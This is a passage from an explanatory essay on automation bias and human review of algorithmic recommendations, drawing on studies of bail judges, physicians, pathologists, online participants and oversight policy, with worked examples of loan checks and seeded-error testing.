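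Research in another American city found nearly the opposite. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied bail decisions in a court where judges could overrule an algorithm. The cases date from October 2016 onwards, according to *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*, a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research. The court assigned cases to judges at random, so the researchers could compare judges who received similar defendants.

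They found that 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. Those judges resemble the loan officer who leaves the bank with 68 errors. The other 10 per cent beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. The study included only 62 judges, as Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note, so about six people were in this group.

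The better judges seem to have made good use of information that the algorithm lacked. They were much less likely to release people when there were aggravating circumstances or a violent charge involving an adult victim. The weaker judges tended to overreact to highly salient events, and they were more likely to jail people with an address in another state, although this wasn't a particularly good predictor of missing court or reoffending. All the judges had the same formal authority to depart from the recommendation, but only a few used it well.

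The results from the two places don't contradict each other, because the tools, the judges and the methods were different. The better a system is, the fewer errors a person can correct and the more correct recommendations they can wrongly override. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also describe a simulation by Kleinberg and colleagues in which a purpose-built algorithm could either reduce crime, mostly missed court dates, by up to 24.7 per cent or reduce the number of people in jail by up to 41.9 per cent. If a court had a system that good, a judge who accepted more of its recommendations might serve defendants and the public better, even though she would have less influence over the outcomes.

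Overrides can also introduce bias. Virginia gives judges a risk assessment to help identify offenders who could safely avoid prison. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that Stevenson and the economist Jennifer Doleac found that judges' likelihood of departing from its advice varied with the offender's age, marital status, job and race. Being Black was linked to longer sentences. The assessment's influence on sentences declined over time, but judges' greater independence from it included this racial disparity.

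Even a perfect record of what defendants did would not fully show which overrides were mistakes. A judge has to weigh the harm of a new crime against the harm of jailing someone unnecessarily, whereas in the loan example each recommendation is either right or wrong. Imai, Shin and colleagues also point out that a risk score predicts only what a person will do if released without bail. It can't show whether bail would prevent a new crime, make no difference, or make one more likely.

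They therefore assessed the Utah decisions under many different assumptions about these costs. As they raised the assumed cost of cash bail, the decisions made with the PSA generally compared better, because judges who saw it imposed bail less often. Under other assumptions the result was unclear. A judge who overrides a recommendation to release someone may have misjudged the risk, or may have judged it correctly but be willing to tolerate less of it than the people who wrote the formula.

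Judges can also become more or less willing to accept a system's recommendations when the system itself has not changed. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* examines bail judges who faced competitive partisan elections. Just before the vote, judges who were up for re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Shortly afterwards they returned to their usual practice. Rates of missed court dates and new offences hardly changed, so there is little sign that agreeing more often improved their decisions. A court that tracked only the acceptance rate might have attributed the rise to growing trust in the algorithm, although the more likely cause was judges' worry about losing their jobs.

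## Do people notice when a recommendation is wrong?

People notice many wrong recommendations but seldom all of them, and how many they notice depends a lot on the kind of mistake. In one recent experiment, participants caught 82 per cent of mistyped figures but only 31 per cent of the errors they could only spot by understanding a set of rules. People also reject some correct recommendations.

### Errors of commission and omission

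Automation bias can lead people to follow wrong advice (an error of commission) or to miss a problem because the system didn't flag it (an error of omission).

Suppose the bank's computer also checks payslips for signs of forgery. If it misreads an honest applicant's income and recommends a refusal, and the loan officer refuses the loan even though the correct figure is on her screen, she makes an error of commission. If it fails to flag a forged payslip and she approves the loan without checking the payslip herself, she makes an error of omission.

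Researchers measure errors of commission by giving people wrong advice and counting how often they follow it. That count includes mistakes people would have made anyway. If officers follow 30 of 100 wrong recommendations, but similar officers without the advice reach the same wrong outcome in 20 of the same 100 files, the advice accounts for only about 10 of the errors. Researchers can therefore add a group that gets no advice, or ask people for an answer before and after the advice and count how often they switch from a correct answer to a wrong one.

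Researchers measure omission by leaving out a warning and counting how many people miss the problem. They again need a comparison group, because people without a warning system miss things too. Most recent experiments measure only commission, so researchers know much less about how often people miss problems that a system doesn't flag.

### Early experiments

In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) tested students, not pilots, in a simple flight simulator. Some had gauges and a computer aid that was usually right, while others had only the gauges. When the aid failed to report a problem, participants who had it missed the problem more often than those without it. When the aid gave an instruction that the gauges contradicted, many participants followed it.

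Later studies found similar errors among doctors. *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* (2020) cites research from 2004 in which experienced physicians failed to overrule wrong advice about mammograms in 33 to 48 per cent of cases. Compared with working unaided, physicians in a 2003 study read electrocardiograms more accurately with correct advice and much less accurately with wrong advice. In *Do as AI say* (2021), Gaube, Suresh and colleagues gave physicians chest X-rays with advice that was sometimes inaccurate. According to *Investigating physician trust in AI systems*, a post about the research, the physicians could not effectively filter out the bad advice.

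Experience offers some protection against wrong recommendations. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had radiologists classify mammograms after telling them that the accompanying suggestions came from an AI. Wrong suggestions made radiologists at every level of experience less accurate, but accuracy fell most among the least experienced.

### How often wrong advice changes a person's mind

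In two experiments reported in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), most people kept their own answer when they were given wrong advice. The experiments compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries. The two groups were similar in age, and everyone had attended university. Each person had seven or ten seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. In most rounds they then received advice from either an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right.

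Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of the easier trials with AI advice, and the public did so in 9.0 per cent. Those trials include ones in which the AI was right, so the figures understate how often people followed wrong advice when they received it. Kahn and colleagues adjusted for differences between the groups and estimated that, in trials with wrong advice, cadets followed it 8.3 per cent of the time and the public 18.2 per cent.

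They suggest that military education and experience with AI help to explain the gap. But the cadets were also much better at the task. In practice rounds without advice, they identified 77 per cent of the aircraft correctly, compared with 52 per cent for the public, which is close to chance. People who are nearly guessing have good reason to accept advice. The gap remained after an adjustment for practice scores, but the public took part in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when more people had used AI tools. The cadets' result also rests on only 20 trials in which they followed wrong advice. A short exercise on a screen can't show how officers would behave in combat.

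People responded similarly to AI and human advice. Members of the public changed their answer in 12.1 per cent of trials with AI advice and 11.1 per cent with human advice. Cadets did so in 6.5 and 6.1 per cent, and neither difference was statistically significant. If people defer about as much to a colleague as to a computer, "automation bias" may partly be a tendency to follow advice in general. Cadets changed their answer more often when they read that the adviser had undergone extensive testing and training (8.5 per cent of trials) than when they read that this was still in progress (4.6 per cent).

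In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology specialists, most with over 15 years' experience, to estimate what percentage of the cells in a tissue image were tumour cells, which is a routine part of their work. Laboratories need this figure because a genetic test may miss a mutation if the sample contains too few tumour cells. One common type of test needs at least 25 per cent.

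The specialists judged 20 images alone, then judged them again two weeks later with estimates from a working AI system. The AI was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest. In 67 of the 560 estimates made with the AI, the specialist crossed the 25 per cent line to agree with it. These changes corrected a mistake in 29 cases and replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one in 38. Rosbach and colleagues put the rate of automation bias at about 7 per cent (38 of 560), within the range of 6 to 11 per cent found in earlier medical research.

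By this measure, the advice introduced nine more wrong judgements than it corrected, even though it made the estimates more accurate on average. Without a time limit, the average error fell from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7. With a ten-second countdown, it fell from 15.3 to 12.2. An AI can make people's estimates more accurate on average and still move some of them to the wrong side of a threshold that affects treatment.

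A standard measure called the weight of advice helps to explain how. It divides the distance a person moves by the distance between her first estimate and the advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate).

If a pathologist first says 20 per cent, the AI says 40 and she settles on 30, the weight she gives the AI is (30 − 20) ÷ (40 − 20) = 0.5. Averaging is a sensible way to combine two independent opinions of similar quality, but if the true figure is 20 per cent, it has moved her from the right side of the 25 per cent line to the wrong side. The specialists in the experiment gave the AI nearly as much weight as their own first estimate, though those with more experience relied on it less.

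Time pressure did not make these reversals more common. There were 19 with the countdown and 19 without it. But the resulting estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown, compared with 19.4 without it.

The 7 per cent figure could be too low, because it is a share of all 560 estimates, including many in which the AI was right and could not have misled anyone. It could also be too high. Pathologists' estimates of tumour cells vary a good deal, and nobody repeated the task without the AI, so some of the 38 reversals might have happened anyway when the specialists looked at the same image two weeks later.

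### Which mistakes people catch

The largest of the recent experiments shows that whether people notice a wrong recommendation depends heavily on the type of error. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,784 people in the United States through a paid online task website. Each person saw ten tables from company reports, each with a greenhouse gas emissions figure that an AI had supposedly taken from it, and had to say whether the figure was correct. The researchers had chosen the figures themselves so that they could control the errors. They measured performance on the last seven tables, where four figures were wrong and three were right.

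| Suggestion | Share of people who judged it correctly |
|---|---|
| Wrong: a mistyped or invented number | 82% |
| Wrong: a real number from the table, but for another year or category | 77% |
| Wrong: a number that breaks the rules for what counts | 31% |
| Right, but only someone with specialist knowledge could tell | 21% |

Participants could catch the first two kinds of error by comparing the suggestion with the table. To catch the third, they had to understand the rules, which were printed at the bottom of every screen. Similarly, a loan officer may notice that the computer has copied an income incorrectly but miss that it has counted a one-off bonus as regular pay. Participants spent about as long on wrong suggestions (54 seconds) as on right ones (55 seconds).

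Beck and colleagues also tested whether extra work discourages people from reporting errors. Half of the participants had to supply the correct figure whenever they marked a suggestion as wrong. They missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct suggestions. Their accuracy was 68 per cent, compared with 66 per cent for the others, and after the researchers adjusted for differences between participants, the two groups were equally accurate. The extra work seems to have made people more accepting without making them less accurate, although the paper's abstract presents it as harmful to human review. The Polish rule that counsellors had to justify every changed profile may have had a similar effect.

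A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no meaningful difference. It also made no meaningful difference whether the first three suggestions were all correct or all wrong.

Attitudes to AI mattered more, although the researchers measured them for fewer than half of the participants. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall, but they also rejected more correct suggestions. Scepticism helped in this experiment because four of the seven suggestions were wrong, but it might not help with a more reliable system.

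An organisation that chooses sceptical reviewers because they catch more errors could end up with worse decisions if most of the system's suggestions are correct. Suppose a sceptic catches 80 per cent of errors and wrongly rejects 20 per cent of correct suggestions, while a more trusting person catches 60 per cent and wrongly rejects 10 per cent. With four wrong suggestions and three right ones, the sceptic makes 1.4 mistakes on average and the trusting person 1.9. But with two wrong suggestions and 98 right ones, the sceptic makes 20 mistakes and the trusting person about 11.

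The experiment had no group that worked without suggestions, so it can't show how many of the missed errors the AI label caused. People who have never worked with emissions data might have broken the same rules without suggestions. They were also doing a short task for a small fee, with no professional reputation at stake.

### When the system itself gets worse

A person may catch individual errors without realising that the system has become unreliable. *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) describes a randomised trial of this, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in November 2026, in which 48 physicians classified heart sounds with help from an AI. Researchers reduced the AI's reliability from 90 per cent to 60, then 50, and finally zero. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81 per cent to about 58.

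At the start, the AI was right nine times in ten, and the physicians would have done better to copy it. In the last block, every suggestion was wrong, and the physicians did much better than they would have by copying it. Each correct answer meant overriding the AI, so they must have overridden it in at least 58 per cent of cases, but they should have done so in all of them.

Misplaced trust does not explain all of the fall in accuracy. As the AI got worse, the physicians also lost the benefit of its correct suggestions. In the last block, the researchers deliberately mismatched the sounds and the visual display, which may have made the recordings harder to classify. To isolate the effect of wrong advice, they would need results from physicians who judged the same recordings without the AI.

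Only six of the 48 physicians (12.5 per cent) said without prompting that the system had got worse, and 18 (37.5 per cent) said so when the researchers asked them directly. Many of the others must have disagreed with the AI repeatedly without concluding that something was wrong with it. Perhaps they treated each disagreement as a difference of opinion about a difficult case and didn't keep count. A loan officer who did the same could correct an error in one recommendation and later accept another recommendation with the same error.

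One group of physicians had to give their own judgement before they saw the AI's answer. This is a common proposal for reducing automation bias, but it did not improve performance. In the last block this group scored 52 per cent, compared with 65 per cent for those who saw the AI's answer first.

Other research supports the proposal. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, describes a study in which both doctors and laypeople deferred more to an AI when they saw its recommendation before forming their own view. The two results don't directly contradict each other, since one concerns deference and the other accuracy. Judging first helps only if the first judgement is good, and it may not be when the evidence is confusing. The gap of 13 percentage points may also be partly due to chance, since the trial had only 48 people.

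The trial tested one diagnostic skill in artificial conditions, and 38 per cent of the participants were still in training. Neely notes that the AI failed far more abruptly than most systems do in practice. That should have made the change easier to notice, so even more people might well miss a slow decline.

### When people reject good advice

Algorithm aversion leads to the opposite mistake. The term comes from a 2015 paper by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, who found that people avoided an algorithm after seeing it make errors, even when it performed better than a human. Participants noticed the errors but drew the wrong conclusion from them. Someone who would be wrong 20 per cent of the time would still make fewer errors by following an algorithm that is wrong 10 per cent of the time.

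Some evidence suggests that doctors behave in a similar way. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, a review article, says that physicians often dismiss accurate suggestions in favour of their first impressions, but may accept wrong ones that fit what they already believe. In that case, their choices may have little to do with trust in the AI. They follow their own views either way, but an observer would count accepting the wrong suggestions as automation bias and dismissing the accurate ones as algorithm aversion.

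Kahn and colleagues report far more algorithm aversion than automation bias in their aircraft experiment. By their count, both cadets and the public rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials. But the researchers counted anyone who didn't change their answer as rejecting the advice. The number of trials in their analysis is roughly what one would expect if it included every easier round with AI advice, even those where the advice matched the person's first answer. If so, many of these people kept their answer because the AI had agreed with them. The researchers acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer.

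A grading experiment published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2026 gives cleaner evidence that people hold an AI to a different standard. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos asked education experts to grade student work using recommended grades. They told some experts that the recommendations came from an AI and others that the same recommendations came from a human grader. *Humans Monitoring AI* (Parker, 2026) reports that the experts corrected harsh grades more when they believed an AI had given them, and that the resulting "equity gap" was 22 per cent larger when the recommendations were labelled as AI.

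The 22 per cent is a relative difference, so it doesn't show how many grades changed or by how much. The experiment also doesn't establish that the experts were wrong to correct the AI. They may have been right to soften its harsh grades and too reluctant to correct those they thought came from a human colleague. But the recommendations were identical, so the label alone was no reason to treat them differently.

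Rejecting good advice can be as harmful as following bad advice. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian passenger plane in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification under extreme stress.

### Experts doing their own jobs

Some of the evidence for automation bias comes from people who had little reason to try hard. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, found nine studies that reported automation bias and four that did not. All four negative studies involved experts on tasks that matched their work. Five of the positive ones recruited people from Amazon's marketplace for paid online tasks, and asked them, for example, to judge whether a criminal would reoffend.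 Another two used people with relevant expertise, such as medical students, but gave them tasks that weren't part of their work. Three studies of experts on realistic tasks did find automation bias, but the evidence in them was much weaker. (These groups add up to ten, not nine, so the counts are approximate.)

Ziadeh and Knoche conclude that much of the automation bias in earlier research may reflect a lack of motivation. People who are paid a small fee for each task earn more by finishing quickly than by checking the AI. However, the experts also knew more about the subject and often had an easier kind of judgement to make, so the comparison can't show which of these differences mattered. A small study that finds no automation bias also doesn't prove that there was none.

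One of the four negative studies is especially informative because it took place in a workplace rather than in a laboratory. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova examined a child-welfare hotline whose software had shown some incorrect risk scores because of a technical fault. Staff deciding which reports to investigate were less likely to follow the software when its score was wrong. They could draw on the call itself and the family's records, which gave them some chance of noticing that a score didn't fit the case.

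Expertise doesn't fully protect people from wrong advice. Such advice misled some of the radiologists who read mammograms and some of the pathologists who estimated tumour cells, even though the work was familiar to them. But the hotline staff show that people can catch errors under ordinary working conditions. People probably catch more errors when they have separate evidence about the case and know what a plausible answer looks like. The bail judges who made worse decisions when they overrode an algorithm also had expertise and extra information, so these advantages don't guarantee good overrides.

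Even when people catch some errors, a person and an AI together may perform worse than one of them would alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of many experiments that tested people, AI systems and the two together. On average, people did better with an AI than without one, but the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to do worse at making decisions and better at creating things.

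Adding the AI usually helped when people outperformed it on their own, but when the AI was better, adding a person usually made the results worse than the AI's alone. This fits the first block of the heart-sound trial, in which physicians scored 81 per cent with an AI that was right 90 per cent of the time. These losses don't show that automation bias was the cause, because a person who follows every recommendation performs exactly as well as the AI. To do worse than a good AI, she has to reject some of its correct advice.

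These averages aren't enough to decide whether an organisation should remove the person. Experiments usually count all mistakes equally, but a bank might accept a few extra small errors if its officers prevented one disastrous loan. Most experiments also don't include the kind of breakdown that occurred at the child-welfare hotline, which is when a person may be most useful.

### Can it be reasonable not to check?

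The word "bias" implies that a person who accepts a wrong recommendation has reasoned badly. But checking takes time, and it may cost more than it saves. Suppose a system's advice is wrong 2 per cent of the time, each error costs 100, and a check catches half of the errors. The most a check can be worth on average is

0.02 × 0.5 × 100 = 1.

If a check costs more than 1, accepting every recommendation unchecked is better, even though 20 in every 1,000 will be wrong. An experiment that included only those 20 cases would show the person following wrong advice every time.

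A check is worth less than 1 if it sometimes leads a person to reject correct advice. Suppose she rejects 1 per cent of the system's correct recommendations, and each of these mistakes also costs 100. This reduces the average value of a check by 0.98 × 0.01 × 100 = 0.98, to 0.02. A reviewer who catches half of the errors and rarely rejects correct advice would therefore add almost nothing to such a reliable system.

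The calculation changes when there is a sign that something is wrong. Suppose the applicant's payslip visibly contradicts the computer's figure in 90 per cent of cases where the recommendation is wrong and 1 per cent of cases where it is right. Among cases with a contradiction, the probability that the recommendation is wrong is

(0.02 × 0.9) ÷ (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.01) ≈ 0.65.

A full check of one of these files is worth about 0.65 × 0.5 × 100 ≈ 32. The term "automation bias" therefore fairly describes an officer's behaviour if she ignores a contradiction in front of her, but less so if she would have had to search for half an hour to find it.

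Many experiments can't distinguish these two situations. They also include far more errors than would be acceptable in a normal workplace. About half of the advice in the aircraft experiment was wrong, as were four of the seven suggestions about company emissions. At an error rate of 50 per cent, a check in the example above would be worth 25, so a participant who knew the rate would have good reason to check. But participants usually don't know the rate, and they may rely on habits formed with everyday software that is nearly always right. Those habits can be sensible outside the laboratory.

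The same difference could make people seem more alert in experiments than they are at work. Lyell and Coiera's review, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made more automation bias errors with a system that was consistently very accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. That might be complacency, or it might be a reasonable response to a system that is usually right. Either way, people are likely to check least when errors are rare, so experiments with many errors may overstate how many people would catch at work.

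Accepting recommendations without checking them is also reasonable only while the system is as reliable as the person thinks. If its error rate rose from 2 to 40 per cent, the value of a check would rise from 1 to 20, but a person who never checked would not find out unless someone told her. Occasional checks can therefore be worth more than the errors they catch, because they also show whether it is still safe to skip the other checks.

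Finally, the person who checks a recommendation may bear little of the loss from an error. Suppose only 5 of the 100 falls on the loan officer, perhaps as a reprimand, and the rest falls on the applicant and the bank. A check is still worth up to 1 overall, but only 0.02 × 0.5 × 5 = 0.05 to her. If checking takes effort that she values at 0.5, she is better off signing without checking, even though a check would make the three parties better off in total.

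## What makes a sign-off more than a formality?

A sign-off improves on a recommendation only if the person giving it can discover a mistake and is prepared to act on it. She needs information beyond the recommendation, the competence to judge it, enough time, the authority to disagree, and no penalty for disagreeing. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) give a similar list in *Humans in the Loop*, an American legal study of people working inside automated processes. They write that it may be legitimate to hold a person responsible if she has the "power, information, judgment, and time" to make the final decision.

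### How the conditions fail

A loan officer who sees only a risk score has nothing to check it against. Sometimes the information exists but doesn't reach the person who needs it. Crootof and colleagues describe how Boeing misled the US aviation regulator about an automated flight-control system on the 737 Max, so that pilots' training materials included too little about it. On the destroyer USS John McCain, a screen showed which station was steering the ship, but the type was so small that neither helmsman realised the wrong station had control. The ship hit another vessel in 2017 and ten sailors died.

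Even well-trained staff can struggle to check a system's recommendations. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, points out that governments usually adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to check its predictions. Checking can be harder than making a prediction unaided. Green cites research on London police who were supposed to check matches from a live facial recognition system and judged them correct at three times the true rate.

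Reviewers run short of time when managers set targets that assume most recommendations need little checking. Suppose the bank expects a loan officer to finish 20 files an hour, and a proper reading takes ten minutes. If she reads four files properly, she has 20 minutes to sign the other 16. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026), an opinion article by a researcher who studies reliance on AI, argues that acceptance becomes routine under such pressure, and that this is as much a rational response to the workplace as a flaw in the reviewer's thinking.

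Some reviewers can't change the outcome at all, such as a clerk whose software allows no other result. Others can change it only with someone's permission. Some American agencies, for example, require a written justification and a supervisor's approval for an override, so the reviewer can only request one.

An override can also be risky for the person who makes it. Many American states require doctors to consult a prescription-monitoring algorithm before they prescribe drugs such as opioids. Appriss, the company behind it, insists that its score doesn't replace the doctor's diagnosis. But as Crootof and colleagues explain, a doctor who overrules the algorithm risks prosecution for overprescribing. Researchers worry that the tool wrongly flags cancer patients as people who go from doctor to doctor in search of drugs. A doctor who recognises this mistake may still leave it uncorrected because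 of the legal risk.

Even a reviewer who meets all five conditions may not improve the decisions. Evidence, expertise and wide authority were not enough for the American bail judges who did worse than an algorithm when they overruled it. An organisation therefore has to test whether its reviewers catch errors and whether any change to the process helps them.

### Prompts that make people think first

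One group of remedies, called cognitive forcing functions, interrupts a reviewer before she can accept a recommendation by habit. They come from medicine and aviation, where they include checklists, a pause before a diagnosis and a rule that doctors must consider an alternative, according to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026).

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, ran an influential early test of the idea with AI advice. They showed 199 people in the United States photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI suggested replacements but misidentified the main source of carbohydrates in a quarter of the meals. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately, sometimes with a statement of the AI's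 confidence. Others were given forcing designs, in which they had to choose an answer before seeing the advice, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to request it. Another group had no AI.

| | No AI | Advice and explanation shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the right ingredient, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
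| Chose the AI's wrong ingredient | n/a | 64% | 48% |

With the forcing designs, people followed a smaller share of the AI's wrong suggestions, but overall accuracy hardly changed. The averages imply that the forcing groups did slightly worse when the AI was right, finding the correct ingredient in roughly 67 per cent of those meals, compared with 72 per cent for people who saw the advice at once. When the AI was wrong, people with no AI still did much better than either group. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment is no reason to prefer having people judge first over a simple delay.

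People also tended to dislike the designs that protected them best. Those who enjoyed demanding mental work gained more than others on the full task, which required choosing both the right ingredient to remove and the best replacement. On the simpler task of finding the ingredient, the two groups improved by similar amounts. Participants were paid $2.50 for a 15-minute online task, whereas a professional who has to wait 30 seconds for every recommendation might soon spend the time on something else. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* warns that too much disruption can overload people and make their work worse.

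More recent evidence on judging first is mixed. For instance, it did not help the physicians in the 2026 heart-sound trial. The bank could still have good reason to use it, because a recorded first judgement shows how often the officer would have agreed with the computer anyway. Assessing every file properly would use up much of the time the software was supposed to save, but the bank could ask for a first judgement on a random 100 of the 1,000 files.

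### Explanations and confidence displays

Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people treat the presence of an explanation as a sign that the system is competent, instead of using it as intended, to follow the system's reasoning and find the faulty step. In their experiment, the AI listed the ingredients it had recognised in a photograph. Participants could have compared the list with the photograph and noticed that the main source of carbohydrates was missing, but most chose the wrong ingredient.

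In other experiments that Green reviews, explanations led some people to put more trust in wrong recommendations, even when the explanations had no basis in how the algorithm worked. In another, people who could see more of a model's workings were worse at detecting its errors.

Spatola cites a Stanford analysis which found that explanations reduce over-reliance when following them takes less effort than doing the task unaided and people have a reason to make that effort. If the bank's computer shows that it took an income of $2,400 from the third line of the March payslip, the officer can check this in seconds. If it lists the weights of 40 factors, assessing the applicant herself would probably be quicker.

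A reviewer can use a confidence display to decide which files to examine most closely. Suppose the system assigns 70 per cent confidence to 100 of its recommendations and 99 per cent to the other 900. If those figures are accurate, about 30 recommendations in the first group and 9 in the second will be wrong. A reviewer who concentrates on the 100 doubtful files will see about 30 of the 39 errors. If the confidence figures are unrelated to accuracy, those 100 files will contain only about four of the errors.

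In the meal experiment, performance did not differ significantly between people who saw the AI's confidence and those who saw only an explanation. The experiment used one task and a simulated system, so it is weak evidence about confidence displays whose accuracy an organisation has checked.

### Sending only doubtful cases to people

If the bank trusts the confidence figures, it can send the officer only the 100 doubtful files and automate the rest. She then has ten times as long for each file. She also has more reason to look carefully, because 30 per cent of the recommendations she sees are wrong, compared with about 4 per cent in the full set. OpenAI does something similar with its coding agent, using a second agent to answer most approval requests and leaving a few to the user.

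This arrangement fails when the system is confident and wrong. The nine errors in the other 900 files now take effect without anyone seeing them. If the software began to misread a new kind of payslip but stayed just as confident, that number could grow and the officer would have no chance to notice. A bank could reduce this risk by adding a random sample of the confident files to her queue. It should also describe the 900 as automated decisions, since her careful review of the other 100 doesn't protect those applicants.

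### Training and equal effort

Training can warn reviewers about a system's known mistakes, but they may not remember the warning when it matters. Green cites research in which automation bias persisted after training and explicit instructions to verify the system's output. Some drivers in the Volvo experiment had learned that the car would not detect certain objects, but still waited for it to brake. Medical research that Buçinca and colleagues review found that prompts at the moment of decision improved diagnoses more than teaching doctors about bias in advance. Training may still be worthwhile for mistakes that reviewers couldn't otherwise recognise, such as a computer routinely counting one-off bonuses as regular pay.

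Another remedy is to make accepting a recommendation take as much effort as rejecting it. In Beck and colleagues' 2025 experiment on company emissions, people accepted recommendations more often when rejecting them took extra work, but they were no less accurate. Removing that extra work may therefore make reviewers disagree more often without making them better at choosing when to disagree.

Another reason to ask for explanations of acceptances is that a supervisor can read them. The bank could require a written reason for each of the 20 overrides and for a random one in 20 of the 980 acceptances, which would be about 69 explanations instead of 1,000. If the officer learns which acceptances she must explain only after she has signed, she has some reason to be able to explain any of them.

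### Seeded errors

The most direct way to find out whether reviewers catch mistakes is to slip known errors, called seeded errors, into their ordinary work and count how many they detect.

Airport baggage screening is the familiar example. Real bombs are so rare that an airport cannot judge a screener by how many she finds, so software occasionally adds a picture of a weapon or bomb to the X-ray image of an ordinary bag. The screener knows this happens but not when. Whether she reports the object or misses it, the software then notifies her that it was a test. Over many bags, her supervisors learn what share of the planted threats she finds, and she practises recognising objects she might otherwise never see.

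Suppose the bank plants 50 wrong recommendations and its officer catches 30. Her detection rate is 30 ÷ 50 = 60 per cent. The approximate 95 per cent interval is

0.60 ± 1.96 × √(0.60 × 0.40 ÷ 50) = 0.60 ± 0.14,

or about 46 to 74 per cent. The bank can't tell from this whether she misses a quarter of errors or more than half. To get the margin down to 5 percentage points, it would need about 370 seeded errors, far too many for one person's workload. It could pool the results of 20 officers who each receive 20, which would measure the review process well but reveal little about any one of them.

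The detection rate also gives a rough estimate of how many errors the officer misses in her real work. If she correctly overrides 12 real errors and her detection rate is 60 per cent, there were probably about 12 ÷ 0.60 = 20 errors, and she missed about 8. The ends of the interval give a range of 4 to 14 missed errors.

This estimate works only if the planted errors resemble the real ones. People in the emissions experiment were much better at catching mistyped numbers than figures that broke the rules. A bank that planted only mistyped incomes could report excellent results while its officers missed most of the errors that require judgement. The planted errors also shouldn't be too frequent, since people tend to look harder when they expect to find errors.

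The bank also has to count false alarms, or an officer could get a perfect score by rejecting everything. If 50 of 1,000 real recommendations are wrong and she catches 60 per cent of those errors, she corrects 30. She does more harm than good if she also rejects more than 30 of the 950 correct ones, or about 3 per cent.

The bank must withdraw each planted refusal before the letter goes out to the applicant. It should also tell staff that the tests exist and not punish individual misses, since punishment would recreate the fear of blame that makes people defer to the system. The tests need to continue after the first month. Spatola reports research in which people relied more over time on systems that gave direct answers, and then failed to notice even obvious errors.

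### Green's argument against relying on oversight

Green thinks that governments have been requiring human review without doing this kind of testing. He examined 41 laws, policies and guidance documents, of which 20 restricted decisions made solely by automated means, 14 emphasised that people must keep their discretion, and seven asked for "meaningful" human involvement. None required an agency to test how well people worked with an algorithm before adopting it.

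Green argues that oversight policies legitimise flawed tools. He starts from evidence that people are bad at deciding when to overrule an algorithm. If so, requiring human review won't remove the errors and biases that made people worry about the algorithm, but it will make them worry less. A government can then adopt a tool that nobody would have allowed it to use unsupervised, and blame the supervisor if something goes wrong.

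Green illustrates this with *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing offenders. The court had doubts about the score's accuracy and fairness, but was reassured that judges kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this incoherent, because the score can improve sentences only by changing some of them, and the court had no reason to permit a score that may not change any.

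Blame can shift in the way Green describes. After a facial recognition error led Detroit police to arrest an innocent man, the police chief blamed careless detectives and said the technology hadn't failed. By his own account, the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. The detectives should have investigated properly, but the department's leaders had given them an unreliable tool. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) also finds that reviews often fail for reasons outside reviewers' control, and warns against making reviewers scapegoats.

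Green proposes that an agency first justify in writing that an algorithm belongs in the decision at all. He doesn't think removing the reviewers is enough on its own. He thinks some uses are unacceptable however accurate the tool is. For the rest, the algorithm's role should depend on how much individual judgement the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. A trustworthy algorithm could make most of the decisions that follow fixed rules, while an untrustworthy one should have no part in decisions that need a lot of judgement. In cases between these, people should decide by themselves unless research shows that the algorithm helps them.

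The agency would also have to show that the proposed oversight works. It would first run laboratory experiments on members of the public, which are cheap, and then repeat them with the staff who would do the job. After adoption it would keep monitoring the overrides. The public or an elected body would have to approve the agency's report before the agency could adopt the system. Green models this step on a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which requires city departments to get the council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

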